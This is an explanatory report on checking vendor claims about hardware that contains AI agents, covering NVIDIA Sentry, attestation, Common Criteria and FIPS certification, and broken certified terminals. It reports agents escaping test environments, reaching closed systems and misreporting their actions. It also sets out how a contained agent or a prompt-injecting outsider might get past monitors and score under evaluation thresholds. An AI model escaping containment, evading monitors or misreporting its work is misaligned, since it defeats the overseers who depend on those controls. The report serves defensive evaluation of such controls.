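# How buyers and regulators should verify vendor claims about hardware AI containment

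## What hardware AI containment is and what its vendors claim

Hardware AI containment is the use of hardware, separate from the software an AI system runs in, to limit what that system can reach or do. Some of this hardware enforces limits, for instance by blocking certain network traffic, while some only monitors and raises an alarm. The most prominent current products are for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose a series of steps and carry them out with tools, for example by running code, reading files or sending requests over the internet.

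Vendors base their case for hardware containment on recent incidents involving AI agents. *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform*, a 28 September announcement from the largest designer of AI chips (NVIDIA, 2026), cites reports from several leading AI laboratories that agents had broken out of test environments, reached systems that should have been closed to them and sometimes misreported what they had done. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* cites incident reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, all from a few weeks of summer 2026. The company concludes that agents need controls they cannot interfere with, and it sells hardware for this purpose.

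Buyers and regulators cannot easily check whether such hardware works. They cannot inspect the inside of the chip, and a faulty limit looks the same as a working one until something tries to exceed it.

### Why put the limit outside the host

The host is the computer, with its operating system, on which the contained AI runs. Most limits on agents are software on the host. For example, a firewall program blocks certain addresses, and a sandbox (a closed-off area where a program runs with few rights) keeps the agent away from most files. These limits depend on the operating system, which controls every program on the machine. A hacker or the agent itself could switch off the firewall and edit the logs after gaining root, the highest level of control over the operating system.

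A separate device is not controlled by the host's operating system. It usually sits at the network connection, because most of what an agent does to the outside world passes through there. A data processing unit, or DPU, is a network card with its own processor and memory; NVIDIA's are called BlueField. NVIDIA's deployment guide *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and SNAP* treats the host as untrusted and the card as a barrier between the host and the network. In this design, administrators manage the card over a separate network. The card appears to the host as an ordinary network card, and the host cannot reach its management functions.

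If the separation holds, root access on the host does not give control of the card. However, the card also runs software, which can have flaws. Moving containment outside the host also does not help prevent harm from permitted actions. For example, an agent with permission to send e-mail can send a ruinous e-mail without crossing any boundary.

### What the hardware can do

A card of this kind can isolate the host from other machines, filter its traffic, or cut a connection entirely. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* describes a service on the BlueField card that also reads small pieces of the host's working memory while the host runs. The service takes information only from kernel structures, the records that the core of the operating system uses to track system activity. An operator can use these records to learn which programs are running, even if the host's own reports are false, but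 they reveal little about what an agent is planning.

Confidential computing instead protects a program from the host. The hardware sets aside an area of memory and encrypts it so that neither the operating system nor the machine's operator can read what is inside. This lets a company run a valuable model on somebody else's servers. A threat model states which attackers, with which access and means, a product should resist. NVIDIA's threat model for this technology includes the host operating system, the cloud provider and the hypervisor, which is the software that divides one machine into several virtual ones. Elsewhere in its documentation, NVIDIA promises "absolute IP protection from the host", though researchers have attacked the technology with some success.

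Attestation lets a distant party check what software a machine is running. The chip holds a secret signing key. As each piece of software loads, the chip computes a short fingerprint of it, then signs a statement containing the fingerprints. The distant party checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those it expects. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a practical use, in which a model's owner ships the model encrypted and a key-management authority releases the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation satisfies an agreed policy.

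Attestation establishes identity and little else. A server can accurately report that it runs the approved software even if that software has a security flaw. NVIDIA's *workload isolation* acknowledges a similar limit in measured boot, which records what a machine loads as it starts. The record helps an auditor afterwards but does not prevent harm. Secure boot is meant to do that by allowing the machine to load only software that a trusted party has signed.

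### NVIDIA's two announcements

The Open Agent Safety Platform of 28 September and the OpenShell Reference Architecture of 21 October are both reference designs that server makers and cloud companies can build from. In both, a software runtime called OpenShell confines the agent on the host, and a monitoring system called Sentry runs outside the host on a BlueField-4 card. *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (Gibson, 2026) reports that in the October version, Rubin systems run the model, Vera processors run the program that turns the model into an agent, and BlueField polices the agent.

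In a technical post on the October design, NVIDIA (2026) lists four components of OpenShell. A gateway manages policies and the life of each sandbox. The sandbox isolates the agent and restricts its access to files and processes. A supervisor, which runs apart from the sandbox, checks outgoing requests against the policy and controls the agent's access to passwords and keys. A policy prover uses formal verification, meaning mathematical proof by computer, to check that a policy grants no more than the maximum permissions the organisation has set. This proof covers the policy but not the code that enforces it, so a flaw in that code could still let the agent do things the policy forbids.

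OpenShell is software on the Vera processor, so the claim to hardware containment rests on Sentry. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry*, by NVIDIA (2026), explains how it works. An agent has to consult its model repeatedly, and BlueField-4 sits on the only path from the agent's machine to the model. A gateway program on the card, DOCA Tower, decrypts the traffic on that path and checks each request against written rules. The memory-reading service checks that the agent's environment still matches an approved list of software, and specialised AI models classify the agent's communications to detect drift from its task. If there is a violation, Sentry can contain the agent "within milliseconds". The records stay on the card for later investigation, where the host can't reach them.

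NVIDIA calls this enforcement "in silicon", but much of Sentry is software running on a separate computer from the host. DOCA Tower builds on Envoy, an open-source program for relaying network traffic, the rules are written policies, and the classifiers are AI models. The hardware keeps Sentry separate from the host, but the quality of its decisions depends on the software. A buyer would want to know the classifiers' error rates.

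Some of NVIDIA's other claims are much broader. In a post about BlueField-4's security functions, it writes that the card "secures any data type, any workload, and any agent". In *How Autonomous AI Agents Become Secure by Design With NVIDIA OpenShell*, it writes that the agent cannot override policies or leak credentials "even if compromised".

Most of the figures that accompany these claims measure speed. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, found that sandboxes started more than three times faster on Vera than on a leading conventional processor, and that agents completed their working loop 1.8 times faster. NVIDIA says that BlueField-4 detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than comparable software-only methods, and that Sentry increases agent capacity by up to 20%. None of these figures measures how many escape attempts were made or how many failed.

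Adoption is also weak evidence, because a company can adopt a product without trying to break it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* that the October design is available now and that the banks BBVA and Santander are exploring it. In its 1 December 2026 release, *NVIDIA and US Technology Leaders Make Agents Faster and Safer*, NVIDIA names IBM, Palantir, CrowdStrike and others as adopters of OpenShell, the software half.

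### Proposed chips that would prove how their owners use them

While NVIDIA's design helps an owner control an agent, a separate group of proposals would help outsiders check on the owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes sealing an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it, with access to all data and instructions going in and out. An owner could use it to prove a statement about the chip's work to a regulator without revealing the work. It could optionally enforce rules on the AI chip as well.

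*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes possible ways to build such guarantees. One example is a trustworthy count of the arithmetic operations in a training run spread over many chips, which would let a developer prove that the run stayed under an agreed size. The paper sets 25 design requirements. For example, outsiders must be able to verify that the system works as intended, and the system must contain no back door for surveillance or control.

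The tamper protection a chip needs depends on whether the adversary is covert or overt. A covert adversary wants to cheat without anyone noticing, so a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, because it ensures that interference with a large number of devices would show. An overt adversary does not mind being seen. For example, a country might leave a treaty and openly strip the devices off its chips. Evidence of tampering would then come too late, so the enclosure must permanently disable the chip before the attacker gets past the guarantee logic or extracts the secret keys.

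These are still proposals, and deploying them on schedule would be difficult. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. They roughly estimated that building the parts into all leading chip designs might take one to four years, and that older chips would stay useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Retrofitting existing chips, for example with a modified network card, would be quicker, but an attacker may find it easier to separate a retrofitted part from the chip it monitors.

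### A claim that something will not happen

Two of NVIDIA's claims about Sentry need different kinds of evidence. The first is that Sentry raises agent capacity by up to 20%, which anyone with the equipment can test by running the same work with and without it. The second is that Sentry stops an agent that tries to leave its boundary, which implies that no agent will leave unstopped. A single escape would refute this, but tests cannot prove it, however many agents Sentry stops.

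Testing still gives a buyer some evidence. If one escape attempt in a hundred would succeed, 300 independent attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so 300 straight failures are fair evidence that the true success rate is below 1%. But this assumes that future attempts resemble the tested ones. An adversary looks for an untested attempt that works, and can then use it every time.

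Much therefore depends on who the adversary is. It may be the contained AI itself, pursuing its task by a method its operators meant to block. It may be an outsider who hijacks the agent, for instance by planting instructions in a web page the agent reads. Or it may be the machine's owner, who has the keys to the building, the administrator passwords and unlimited time to open the machine and tamper with it.

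A product that is strong against one of these can be useless against another. Sentry's owner writes its policies and controls the network over which administrators manage the card, so an owner who wants to release an agent from containment can presumably change the settings. A regulator who worries about the owner needs something closer to the sealed enclosure. Confidential computing addresses the owner, but it hides the workload from outside inspection, which may be the opposite of what someone monitoring an AI wants. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA's current implementation of confidential computing also blocks third-party devices from reading the accelerator's memory directly. A buyer who wants both memory monitoring and confidential computing should ask whether any one configuration supports them together.

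### The five parts of a testable claim

A containment claim is testable when it has five parts:

- **Property:** what will not happen, or what will happen instead and how fast.
- **Adversary:** who is trying to get past the limit, with what access, skill and equipment.
- **Boundary:** which components do the containing, which routes they cover, and what else a buyer has to trust.
- **Configuration:** the exact hardware, software versions and settings.
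- **Period:** the dates for which the claim holds, and what happens to it after an update.

For example, according to the October release as Gibson gives it, if an agent tries to move outside its software boundary, Sentry "quarantines and stops it in milliseconds". The table shows what this claim does and doesn't establish.

| Part | Stated | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Sentry quarantines and stops the agent, in milliseconds | How many milliseconds, and whether from the attempt or from its detection; what share of attempts Sentry detects; whether "stops" covers programs the agent has already started |
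| Adversary | An agent | Whether it has root on the host; whether a skilled outsider is helping it; how many tries it gets |
| Boundary | The agent's software boundary, with Sentry on BlueField-4 as the enforcer | Which routes bypass the card; whose keys, firmware and staff a buyer must trust |
| Configuration | BlueField-4 running Sentry | Software versions; the policy in force; whether the claim extends to the desktop and edge machines that the architecture also supports |
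| Period | Nothing | Start, end and the effect of updates |

NVIDIA's post on Sentry fills some of these gaps. It describes the system as trustworthy even when the host is not, which suggests that the adversary may have root. NVIDIA also says there that the classifiers can work either inline, on the path of the traffic, or out of band, away from it. This choice affects what a response time of milliseconds can prevent. A check that holds a message until it passes can keep a secret from leaving, but if the check runs on a copy while the original travels on, the secret may be gone before the agent stops. At 800 gigabits a second, the top speed at which NVIDIA says BlueField-4 enforces network policy, 100 megabytes can pass in one millisecond, far more than the few bytes in a password.

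NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* is much more precise about adversaries than the company's launch material. It covers a related design for agents, the Secure Agent Workspace, and sets out which controls remain at four levels of compromise: a misled agent, an exploit without special privileges, root on the workspace's operating system, and control of the hypervisor. At the root level, NVIDIA lists detection of odd traffic from outside the workspace, a kill switch and withdrawal of the user's access. It puts compromise of the hypervisor out of scope and leaves it to whoever provides the virtual machines. Such a statement is useful to a buyer because it shows where the vendor's responsibility ends.

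The same document shows that protection can depend heavily on configuration. Confidential computing is an optional layer in the design, and NVIDIA lists the BlueField card as "optional, future". A customer could therefore install the Secure Agent Workspace as described without a separate card enforcing anything.

None of this specifies how long the claim holds. Vendors update firmware, customers rewrite policies, and agents improve, so a card bought in 2026 may have to contain a far more capable agent in 2029. Without a date and a version, the claim about milliseconds effectively covers every later release of Sentry and every later agent, which no test run in 2026 could support. Security certificates narrow the claim by limiting the result to one version of a product in one configuration.

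## What a security certificate establishes

Common Criteria is the international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of IT products. A vendor describes how its product protects itself, an accredited laboratory checks the description, and a certification scheme, usually a government body, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Public agencies rely on these certificates when they buy firewalls, passport chips or operating systems, because few of them could examine such products themselves. More than thirty countries have agreed to recognise each other's certificates, within limits.

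A certificate specifies an exact version, a set configuration, a class of attacker and an expiry date, all of which NVIDIA's claim about Sentry lacked. But the vendor has a lot of influence over most of these, so it can earn a genuine certificate for a very modest claim.

### From security target to certificate

The vendor starts the process by applying to the scheme, and it usually chooses and pays the laboratory. It then writes the security target, the document that sets out its claims about the product. The security target also defines the target of evaluation, which is the part of the product that the laboratory will examine. Everything outside that part belongs to the "operational environment", and the evaluators assume that it behaves as the vendor describes.

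Patel (2026), a former evaluator at an accredited American laboratory, describes how evaluations go wrong in *SoK*. The laboratory checks the product against the security target, and "nothing more is examined, and nothing less". A vendor can also exclude a security function from the evaluation by declaring that something outside the product performs it. For example, if the vendor declares that a company's directory server handles logins, the laboratory assumes the login check works instead of testing it. The vendor of a containment card could do the same with the network that administrators use to manage the card.

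Next, the vendor hands over design documents, test records and user guidance. The evaluators follow the guidance to set up the product in its evaluated configuration, run their tests and look for vulnerabilities. They record each verdict in an evaluation technical report and send it to the scheme. If the scheme accepts the report, it writes a certification report and issues the certificate.

| Document | Who writes it | Who checks it | Public? |
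|---|---|---|---|
| Security target | Vendor, often with a consultant | Laboratory and scheme | Yes, sometimes with details removed |
| Design documents | Vendor | Laboratory | No |
| User guidance | Vendor | Laboratory | Customers usually get it |
| Evaluation technical report | Laboratory | Scheme | No |
| Certification report and certificate | Scheme | | Yes |

The evaluation technical report would be the most useful of these to a sceptical buyer, because it records what the evaluators tried and what they found. The buyer has to ask the vendor for it, and the vendor may refuse.

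### Protection profiles and the two kinds of requirement

A security target's functional requirements cover what the product must do, such as encrypting stored data or keeping an audit log. Its assurance requirements cover the evidence that the product does so, such as design documents, independent tests and a search for vulnerabilities. *Common Criteria (for Information Technology Security Evaluation)*, a set of university lecture slides by Matyáš, lists eleven classes of functional requirement and nine of assurance requirement. A vendor can have a few functions examined in depth or many examined lightly, and the product is "Common Criteria certified" either way.

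To make products comparable, an industry group or a government can write a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one class of product. Matyáš teaches his students about a German profile for USB storage sticks, which considers an authorised user and a stranger who gets hold of the stick. The threats include the stranger reading the data, the stranger locking the owner out by changing the password, and a power failure that leaves data unencrypted. A vendor that conforms to the profile has to counter all of these.

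Vendors often help to write the profile for their own products. For example, the trade association Eurosmart issued new profiles for security chips (*BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026*, 2026), and the chip makers Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics sponsored the work together with Thales. These companies know the attacks on such chips better than almost anyone, but they also have an interest in requirements they can meet.

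### The seven assurance levels

An evaluation assurance level, or EAL, is a predefined set of assurance requirements. The level reflects how deeply the evaluators examined the product, so a higher level does not mean that the product has more protections. Each EAL includes a vulnerability analysis graded from 1 to 5, and this grade sets how strong an attacker the product should withstand.

| Level | Official description | Vulnerability analysis | Attacker to withstand |
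|---|---|---|---|
| EAL 1 | Functionally tested | Grade 1 | Basic |
| EAL 2 | Structurally tested | Grade 2 | Basic |
| EAL 3 | Methodically tested and checked | Grade 2 | Basic |
| EAL 4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Grade 3 | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL 5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Grade 4 | Moderate |
| EAL 6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | Grade 5 | High |
| EAL 7 | Formally verified design and tested | Grade 5 | High |

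"Semiformal" means that the vendor describes the design in a restricted language with defined meanings, and "formal" means that this language is also based on mathematics.

A vendor can add individual requirements to a package, usually shown by a plus sign. These additions can matter more than the level itself. Many profiles for smartcards and passports require EAL 4 with grade 5 vulnerability analysis, so a passport chip at "EAL 4+" may have been tested against much stronger attackers than an operating system at plain EAL 4. A buyer should therefore check the vulnerability grade, which certificates list as AVA_VAN followed by a number.

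The United States has given up these levels. Under its rule of exact conformance, every product in a category must match the same protection profile exactly, except where the profile allows options. The laboratory carries out each of the test instructions published with the profile. This makes it easy to compare two firewalls and gives vendors less room to leave out awkward functions, but buyers lose the deeper levels of examination. According to Patel, the vulnerability analysis in these evaluations consists of searching public sources for known flaws and testing whatever turns up, assuming an attacker of basic strength.

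The 2022 edition of the standard allows for both traditions, which it calls attack-based and specification-based evaluation (ISO/IEC, 2022). For containment, attack-based evaluation is closer to what a buyer needs, because an adversary may try things that nobody listed. Specification-based evaluation is good at showing that a product does the ordinary things its vendor promised.

### How evaluators look for vulnerabilities

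*CEM:2022* (2022), the methodology that accompanies the Common Criteria standard, sets out how evaluators search for weaknesses at each grade. At grade 1 they search public sources for known weaknesses and test whether any apply. At grade 2 they also use their experience of similar products to look for flaws in the vendor's documents. At grade 3 they also look more closely at any parts of the design that concerned them during the evaluation. At grades 4 and 5 they must plan the search in advance and cover all the design evidence, including source code or circuit descriptions.

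When the evaluators find a possible attack, they estimate the attack potential it would require by scoring five factors and adding up the points.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; two months 7; three 10; four 13; five 15; six 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
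| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

An attack that scores 0 to 9 is rated basic, 10 to 13 enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 moderate, 20 to 24 high, and 25 or more "beyond high". To pass at grade 5, a product must have no working attack that scores below 25. The threshold is 20 for grade 4, 14 for grade 3, and 10 for grades 1 and 2.

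Suppose an attack takes an expert (6 points) about three weeks (4) and requires information that the vendor shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3), moderate access to the product (4) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 21, so the product fails at grade 5 but passes at grade 4. If the attack required critical design secrets (11) instead of information shared under the agreement, the total would be 29 and the product would also pass at grade 5.

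A product can pass evaluation with a flaw that only attacks beyond the claimed attack potential could exploit. Evaluators call this a residual vulnerability and record it in the evaluation technical report, which the public does not see, so the vendor, the laboratory and the scheme may all know about a weakness that the buyer does not. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) confirms that evaluators need not test such attacks.

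Scores can also fall while the product stays the same. If someone publishes the restricted information and a ready-made tool, the attack in the example might take a proficient person (3) a week (1) with public knowledge (0). The total would then drop from 21 to 12, and the product would fail even at grade 3.

If the attacker is a contained AI agent, its window of opportunity scores 0 on this scale because it is inside the boundary all day. Equipment and knowledge also score 0 if the agent uses only public information and the software it can reach, so only time and expertise add points. An expert-level attack then scores 8 if it takes two weeks and 10 if it takes three. A product could therefore pass at grade 2, the grade that comes with EAL 2 and EAL 3, even though an expert-level agent could break out of it in three weeks. At grade 5, the product would have to withstand such an attack for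 more than six months.

These times are for an attacker who works at human speed. If an AI system did an expert's seven months of work in three weeks, the same attack's score would fall from 25 points to 10. The method doesn't prevent evaluators from accounting for this, but a buyer should ask whether they did.

The point values are also rough. Common Criteria describes them as not mathematically proven and warns that several flaws, each hard to exploit alone, may be easier to exploit together. It also lets schemes adjust the values for particular technologies. Smartcard chips have their own scoring guidance, and ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) provides guidance for devices in protective housings. The proposed guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure would probably fall under the ENISA guidance. The same score can mean different things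 under different guidance, so buyers should not compare scores across product types.

### Reading a certificate from 2026

On 17 February 2026, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified an Infineon security chip under the number BSI-DSZ-CC-1272-2026. The chip is for smartcards, not AI, but like containment hardware, it has to keep secret keys from someone who holds the device. Few products of any kind go through a tougher evaluation. The table covers the main lines of BSI's *Cybersecurity Certification EUCC-3087-2026-02-0001* (2026).

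| Line on the certificate | Meaning for a buyer |
|---|---|
| IFX_CCI_00007Ah/8Fh A11, R11, M11 with optional Crypto Suite | Two closely related chips, in these design versions only |
| Evaluation facility: TÜV Informationstechnik GmbH | The laboratory, a private company in Essen |
| Security IC Platform Protection Profile, 13 January 2014 | The standard requirements for this class of chip, as of twelve years earlier |
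| EAL 6, with ALC_FLR.1 and ATE_SDP.1 | The second-highest depth of examination, plus two extra requirements; the first concerns how Infineon handles flaws |
| EUCC High with AVA_VAN.5 | The upper level of the EU scheme, with the top grade of vulnerability analysis |
| Recognition for components up to EAL 2 and ALC_FLR only | Most of the depth does not count internationally |
| Valid until 16 February 2031 | Five years, unless BSI renews or withdraws it |
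| Not an endorsement; no warranty | BSI does not vouch for the chip in general |

The certification report (BSI, 2026) specifies firmware version 80.510.04.03 and version 5.02.003 of the optional cryptographic software, so the product name alone does not identify what BSI certified. The certificate does not cover chips running other firmware unless Infineon has applied to extend it. The EU's public register is less helpful because its entry, ENISA's *IFX_CCI_00007Ah/8Fh A11, R11, M11 with optional Crypto Suite* (2026), refers readers to a table in the security target for the version.

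The laboratory tested one of the two chips, from a single TSMC factory in Taiwan, with all its features switched on. BSI extended the result to the other variants because they differ only in which modules Infineon has blocked. This extension seems reasonable for blocked features, though it depends on Infineon blocking them properly.

The EU scheme has two levels, "substantial" and "high", and vulnerability grades 3, 4 and 5 all count as high. Only the code AVA_VAN.5 after the word "high" shows that this chip met the top grade. BSI reports that the laboratory planned intensive penetration tests, including physical tampering, and that the chip resisted attackers with high attack potential "in the intended environment".

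The line about EAL 2 comes from the international recognition arrangement, whose members accept each other's certificates only up to that level, except for certificates based on certain jointly written profiles. A member country outside Europe therefore need not recognize the chip's certification above EAL 2. Recognition goes further within Europe. For example, BSI (2025) notes in its report on an earlier Infineon chip, also certified at EAL 6, that a European agreement covered all of the chip's assurance components.

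The certificate confirms the chip's resistance to attack as of the day of issue. Attack methods can change considerably in five years, and BSI does not claim that the chip will resist new ones throughout that period. It recommends regular reassessment, for example every year, where a buyer needs up-to-date results, and expects users to plan for new attacks in the meantime. The profile was also close to being replaced, and its successor appeared on 25 February 2026, eight days after the certificate.

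BSI did not evaluate everything that a secure product depends on. The developer of the software on the chip has to handle keys properly. The evaluation excluded the chip's delivery from Infineon to the card maker, and a chip ordered with its loading function disabled does not fully protect itself in transit. BSI also did not rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms. BSI's table marks triple DES, an old cipher, and RSA keys shorter than 2,800 bits as below the level it considers secure for general use. The certified chip supports both, so a customer could build a weak product while still using the certified version.

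An outsider cannot check much of this because the full security target, the laboratory's reports, and the industry's catalogue of attack methods that the laboratory used are all confidential. The public can see that the chip passed a demanding test, but not which attacks the laboratory tried.

### How scope shrinks a claim

Microsoft obtained an EAL 4 certificate for Windows 2000 in 2002, after spending three years and millions of dollars. The certificate applied to the system with one particular service pack and one patch. It relied on a protection profile that, as Matyáš quotes it, suits a "nonhostile and well-managed user community" and is meant to stop "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. The profile does not cover determined attackers with money, and it requires every other computer on the network to be under the same management and follow the same security rules.

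Hardly any office computer in 2002 met these conditions, since most were connected to the internet. Evaluators at EAL 4 do test the product and search it for vulnerabilities, so the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro went too far when he concluded that the rating reveals "absolutely nothing about the quality of the software itself". But they test within the assumptions, which here excluded the attackers that most customers worried about. A containment product with a similar profile would be useless, because the contained agent may be the hostile user.

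Scope can also shrink during the evaluation. In September 2018 the Norwegian scheme certified two series of network cameras from the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision (certificate SERTIT-115). According to sec-certs, a certificate database maintained by researchers, the target of evaluation was the camera's circuit board with one specific firmware. The headline of Bannister (2018), *Hikvision Evaluation IP series gains Common Criteria cybersecurity certification*, omits this limit. The article gives the level as EAL 2 with an added requirement on fixing flaws, so the cameras only had to withstand attackers of basic strength.

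The security target's document history shows how the boundary of the evaluation changed over six months (Hikvision, 2018). The revisions added a list of out-of-scope services, dropped a software development kit, added a different programming interface and moved to newer firmware. These changes were not improper, and some responded to the evaluators' comments. But a customer who uses one of the excluded services is relying on something the certificate does not cover.

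If a camera's security target treats the local network as safe, the evaluators have no reason to test an attack from a hijacked printer in the same building. Likewise, if a containment card's vendor treats the management network as safe, they have no reason to test attacks from that network. Before relying on a certificate, a buyer should check whether each assumption in the security target is true of the buyer's own site, which takes an afternoon and needs no laboratory.

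### Borrowed certificates and FIPS 140

A vendor can also advertise a certificate that belongs to only one component. Fortanix, a data security company, sells a platform for running AI agents on NVIDIA's confidential computing hardware. *Agentic AI with Verifiable Trust, Security & Sovereignty for AI Factories* (Jaiswal and Bontha, 2025), a post on the company's website, describes Fortanix's key management system as "anchored in a FIPS 140-2 Level 3 validated HSM". A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without letting them out.

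FIPS 140 is a standard of the US government for cryptographic modules, which are the chips, devices or programs that carry out encryption. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and the US standards institute NIST runs the validation programme together with a Canadian agency. Unlike the EALs, its four levels mostly grade protections:

- **Level 1** requires approved algorithms that work correctly, with almost no physical protection.
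- **Level 2** adds signs of tampering, such as seals, and requires operators to log in by role.
- **Level 3** adds stronger barriers against physical access, erases unprotected keys when someone opens the cover, and requires each operator to log in individually.
- **Level 4** adds a complete protective envelope and defences against extreme voltages and temperatures.

A Level 3 certificate is good evidence that a thief would struggle to get keys out of the module. Jaiswal and Bontha conclude more from it, writing that the cryptographic control must rest on such a module so that the release of keys "is provably enforced". But in their description, the decision to release a key also depends on attestation of the processor and graphics chip, on policy, and on separate management software that issues identities to approved workloads. The module's validation does not cover these parts. If the policy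 is wrong or the management software accepts a false identity, the module will release the key to the wrong program even though it is working as designed.

Fortanix accurately describes only the module as validated, not the whole platform, but a hurried buyer could easily read this as a claim about the containment of AI agents. Jaiswal and Bontha also give no certificate number, which a buyer would need to look up the module's version and current status.

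The status matters because FIPS 140-2 dates from 2001 and has a successor, FIPS 140-3. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the last active day for FIPS 140-2 certificates. After that, they move to a historical list. US agencies should not rely on listed certificates for new purchases, but they may keep using existing equipment if they accept the risk. The move does not mean that anyone has broken these modules. Fortanix published its wording in October 2025, so a buyer reading it now should ask whether the module has since passed FIPS 140-3 validation.

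Common Criteria has a sounder way to build on a component's certificate, called composite evaluation. For Infineon's chip, the laboratory wrote a report for whoever evaluates the finished card. Those evaluators must check that the card's software follows the chip's security instructions, and they test the chip and software together. BSI's 2025 chip certificate also requires Infineon to refer to the certification report whenever it advertises the certificate, and to give customers the report, security target and guidance. A buyer of containment hardware can ask for the same documents for every certified part, and ask which evaluation covered the parts together.

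### No protection profile for AI containment

In July 2026 the official Common Criteria list, *Protection Profiles*, had 285 entries, including a few duplicates. Almost a third were for smartcards and similar chips. The list included profiles for voting machines, taxi computers, alcohol interlocks and the identification of waste bins, but none for AI systems or for hardware designed to contain them. It leaves out drafts and the profiles that international technical communities write jointly, so a profile for either may be in development.

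Some existing profiles cover parts of a containment product. One covers baseboard management controllers, the small processors that let administrators control a server from outside its operating system. Others cover firewalls, virtualization and trusted execution environments, and a US module covers proxies that decrypt and inspect traffic, as Sentry's gateway does. A vendor could use these to certify much of the product's supporting infrastructure. Under the EAL system, it could also write a security target without a profile, but it would then choose the requirements itself, and buyers could not easily compare the result with a rival product.

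The AI classifiers are the hardest part to certify. Patel explains that profiles work because the people who write them can list what a product must do. For example, a firewall must support certain encryption methods and key lengths, and the evaluator tests each one. There is no such list for a classifier that watches an agent for signs of drift. It learned its behaviour from examples, and nobody can list all its failures beforehand, so people find them by experimenting. Patel finds it unclear what a functional requirement for a classifier should specify.

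A certification standard could require a detection rate, such as 99% on a fixed set of recorded agent behaviour. A laboratory could test this easily, and the result would be useful. But an agent could still look for the 1% of behaviour that goes undetected, and if the test set became public, vendors could train their classifiers to pass it.

Updates are a further difficulty because each retraining changes the classifier's version, and an evaluation can take months or years. A vendor that retrains every week to keep up with new agents would almost never be running the certified version. Freezing the classifier would preserve the certificate, but the classifier would then be used on new agents that it wasn't trained on.

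The most useful certificate available soon would probably exclude the classifiers. It could cover the separation between host and card, the start-up of the card's software, and the fixed rules that block or allow traffic. Evaluators know how to examine all three, and could do so under the stated assumption that the host is hostile. The vendor would have to state plainly that the certificate does not cover detecting AI misbehaviour, and buyers would need other evidence for that.

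## Payment terminals and encrypted drives that were broken despite certification

Independent researchers have broken several certified products with modest effort. In the three cases below, the weakness was simple, and certification failed to rule it out for a different reason each time. The payment terminals did not meet their stated requirements, the encrypted drives relied on software that the validation did not cover, and the rules for random number generators left out a necessary requirement.

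### Card payment terminals

A PIN entry device is the shop terminal where a customer inserts a bank card and types a PIN. In *Thinking inside the box* (2008), the Cambridge researchers Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson examined two of the most widely used models in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. They bought them online for under $20 each.

Visa had approved both models. Its rules required a terminal to meet at least one of four conditions: defeating the tamper detection costs more than $25,000 per device, the terminal detects a PIN-stealing bug, inserting such a bug takes more than ten hours, or inserting it costs more than $25,000. The Ingenico model had also passed an evaluation against a Common Criteria protection profile written for APACS, the British banks' trade association. The profile required the terminal to resist the addition of "any PIN tapping device".

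The researchers recorded card details and PINs from both models without setting off the tamper detection. The basic tool was a paper clip, and the work took minutes with some practice. In February 2008 they repeated the attack for the BBC programme *Newsnight* on a terminal in a London shop, with the owner's consent, and obtained a journalist's card details and PIN. A thief could use these to make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash from machines that still accepted the strip. Drimer and colleagues concluded that neither terminal met any of Visa's four conditions.

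Most of the tamper protection worked as intended, but it mainly guarded the banks' cryptographic keys. The customer's PIN and card details travelled unencrypted between card and terminal, over a connection that the protection did not adequately cover. The banks had chosen cheaper cards that could not encrypt the PIN, which saved them perhaps $1 a card across 70 million accounts.

An industry insider told the researchers that the individual modules met or exceeded best practice, but designers had no guidance on how their module fitted into the whole system. The core specifications were 726 pages long, with another 2,126 pages on testing and 810 from Visa. Each designer could therefore hope somebody else had dealt with the exposed connection. A containment product that combines a network card, host software and a model gateway from different suppliers could fail in the same way.

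### "Evaluated" and "certified"

The Ingenico terminal was "Common Criteria Evaluated" but not "Common Criteria Certified". A certified product has passed a scheme's review, while "evaluated" implies only that a laboratory examined it. APACS itself approved the terminal, based on a secret report from a laboratory it would not name. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that then ran the national scheme, did not know about the device.

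GCHQ told the researchers that it objected only when somebody falsely called a product certified. The official Common Criteria website added to the confusion by titling its list of certified products "List of evaluated products". According to a follow-up article, *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2009), the site later renamed the list "Certified Product List". The list contained no payment terminals as of November 2009.

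Shops and cardholders relied on the evaluation but could not read the report. APACS insisted that evaluations be done under non-disclosure agreements, and said it knew of no credible evaluation method that made reports public. GCHQ replied that reports on certified devices must be public under the international recognition arrangement. GCHQ presumably meant the scheme's certification report, since the laboratory's technical report normally stays confidential. No scheme had certified the terminal, so even the shorter public report did not exist. One of the researchers had seen expert witnesses for the banks rely in court on a terminal being "certified".

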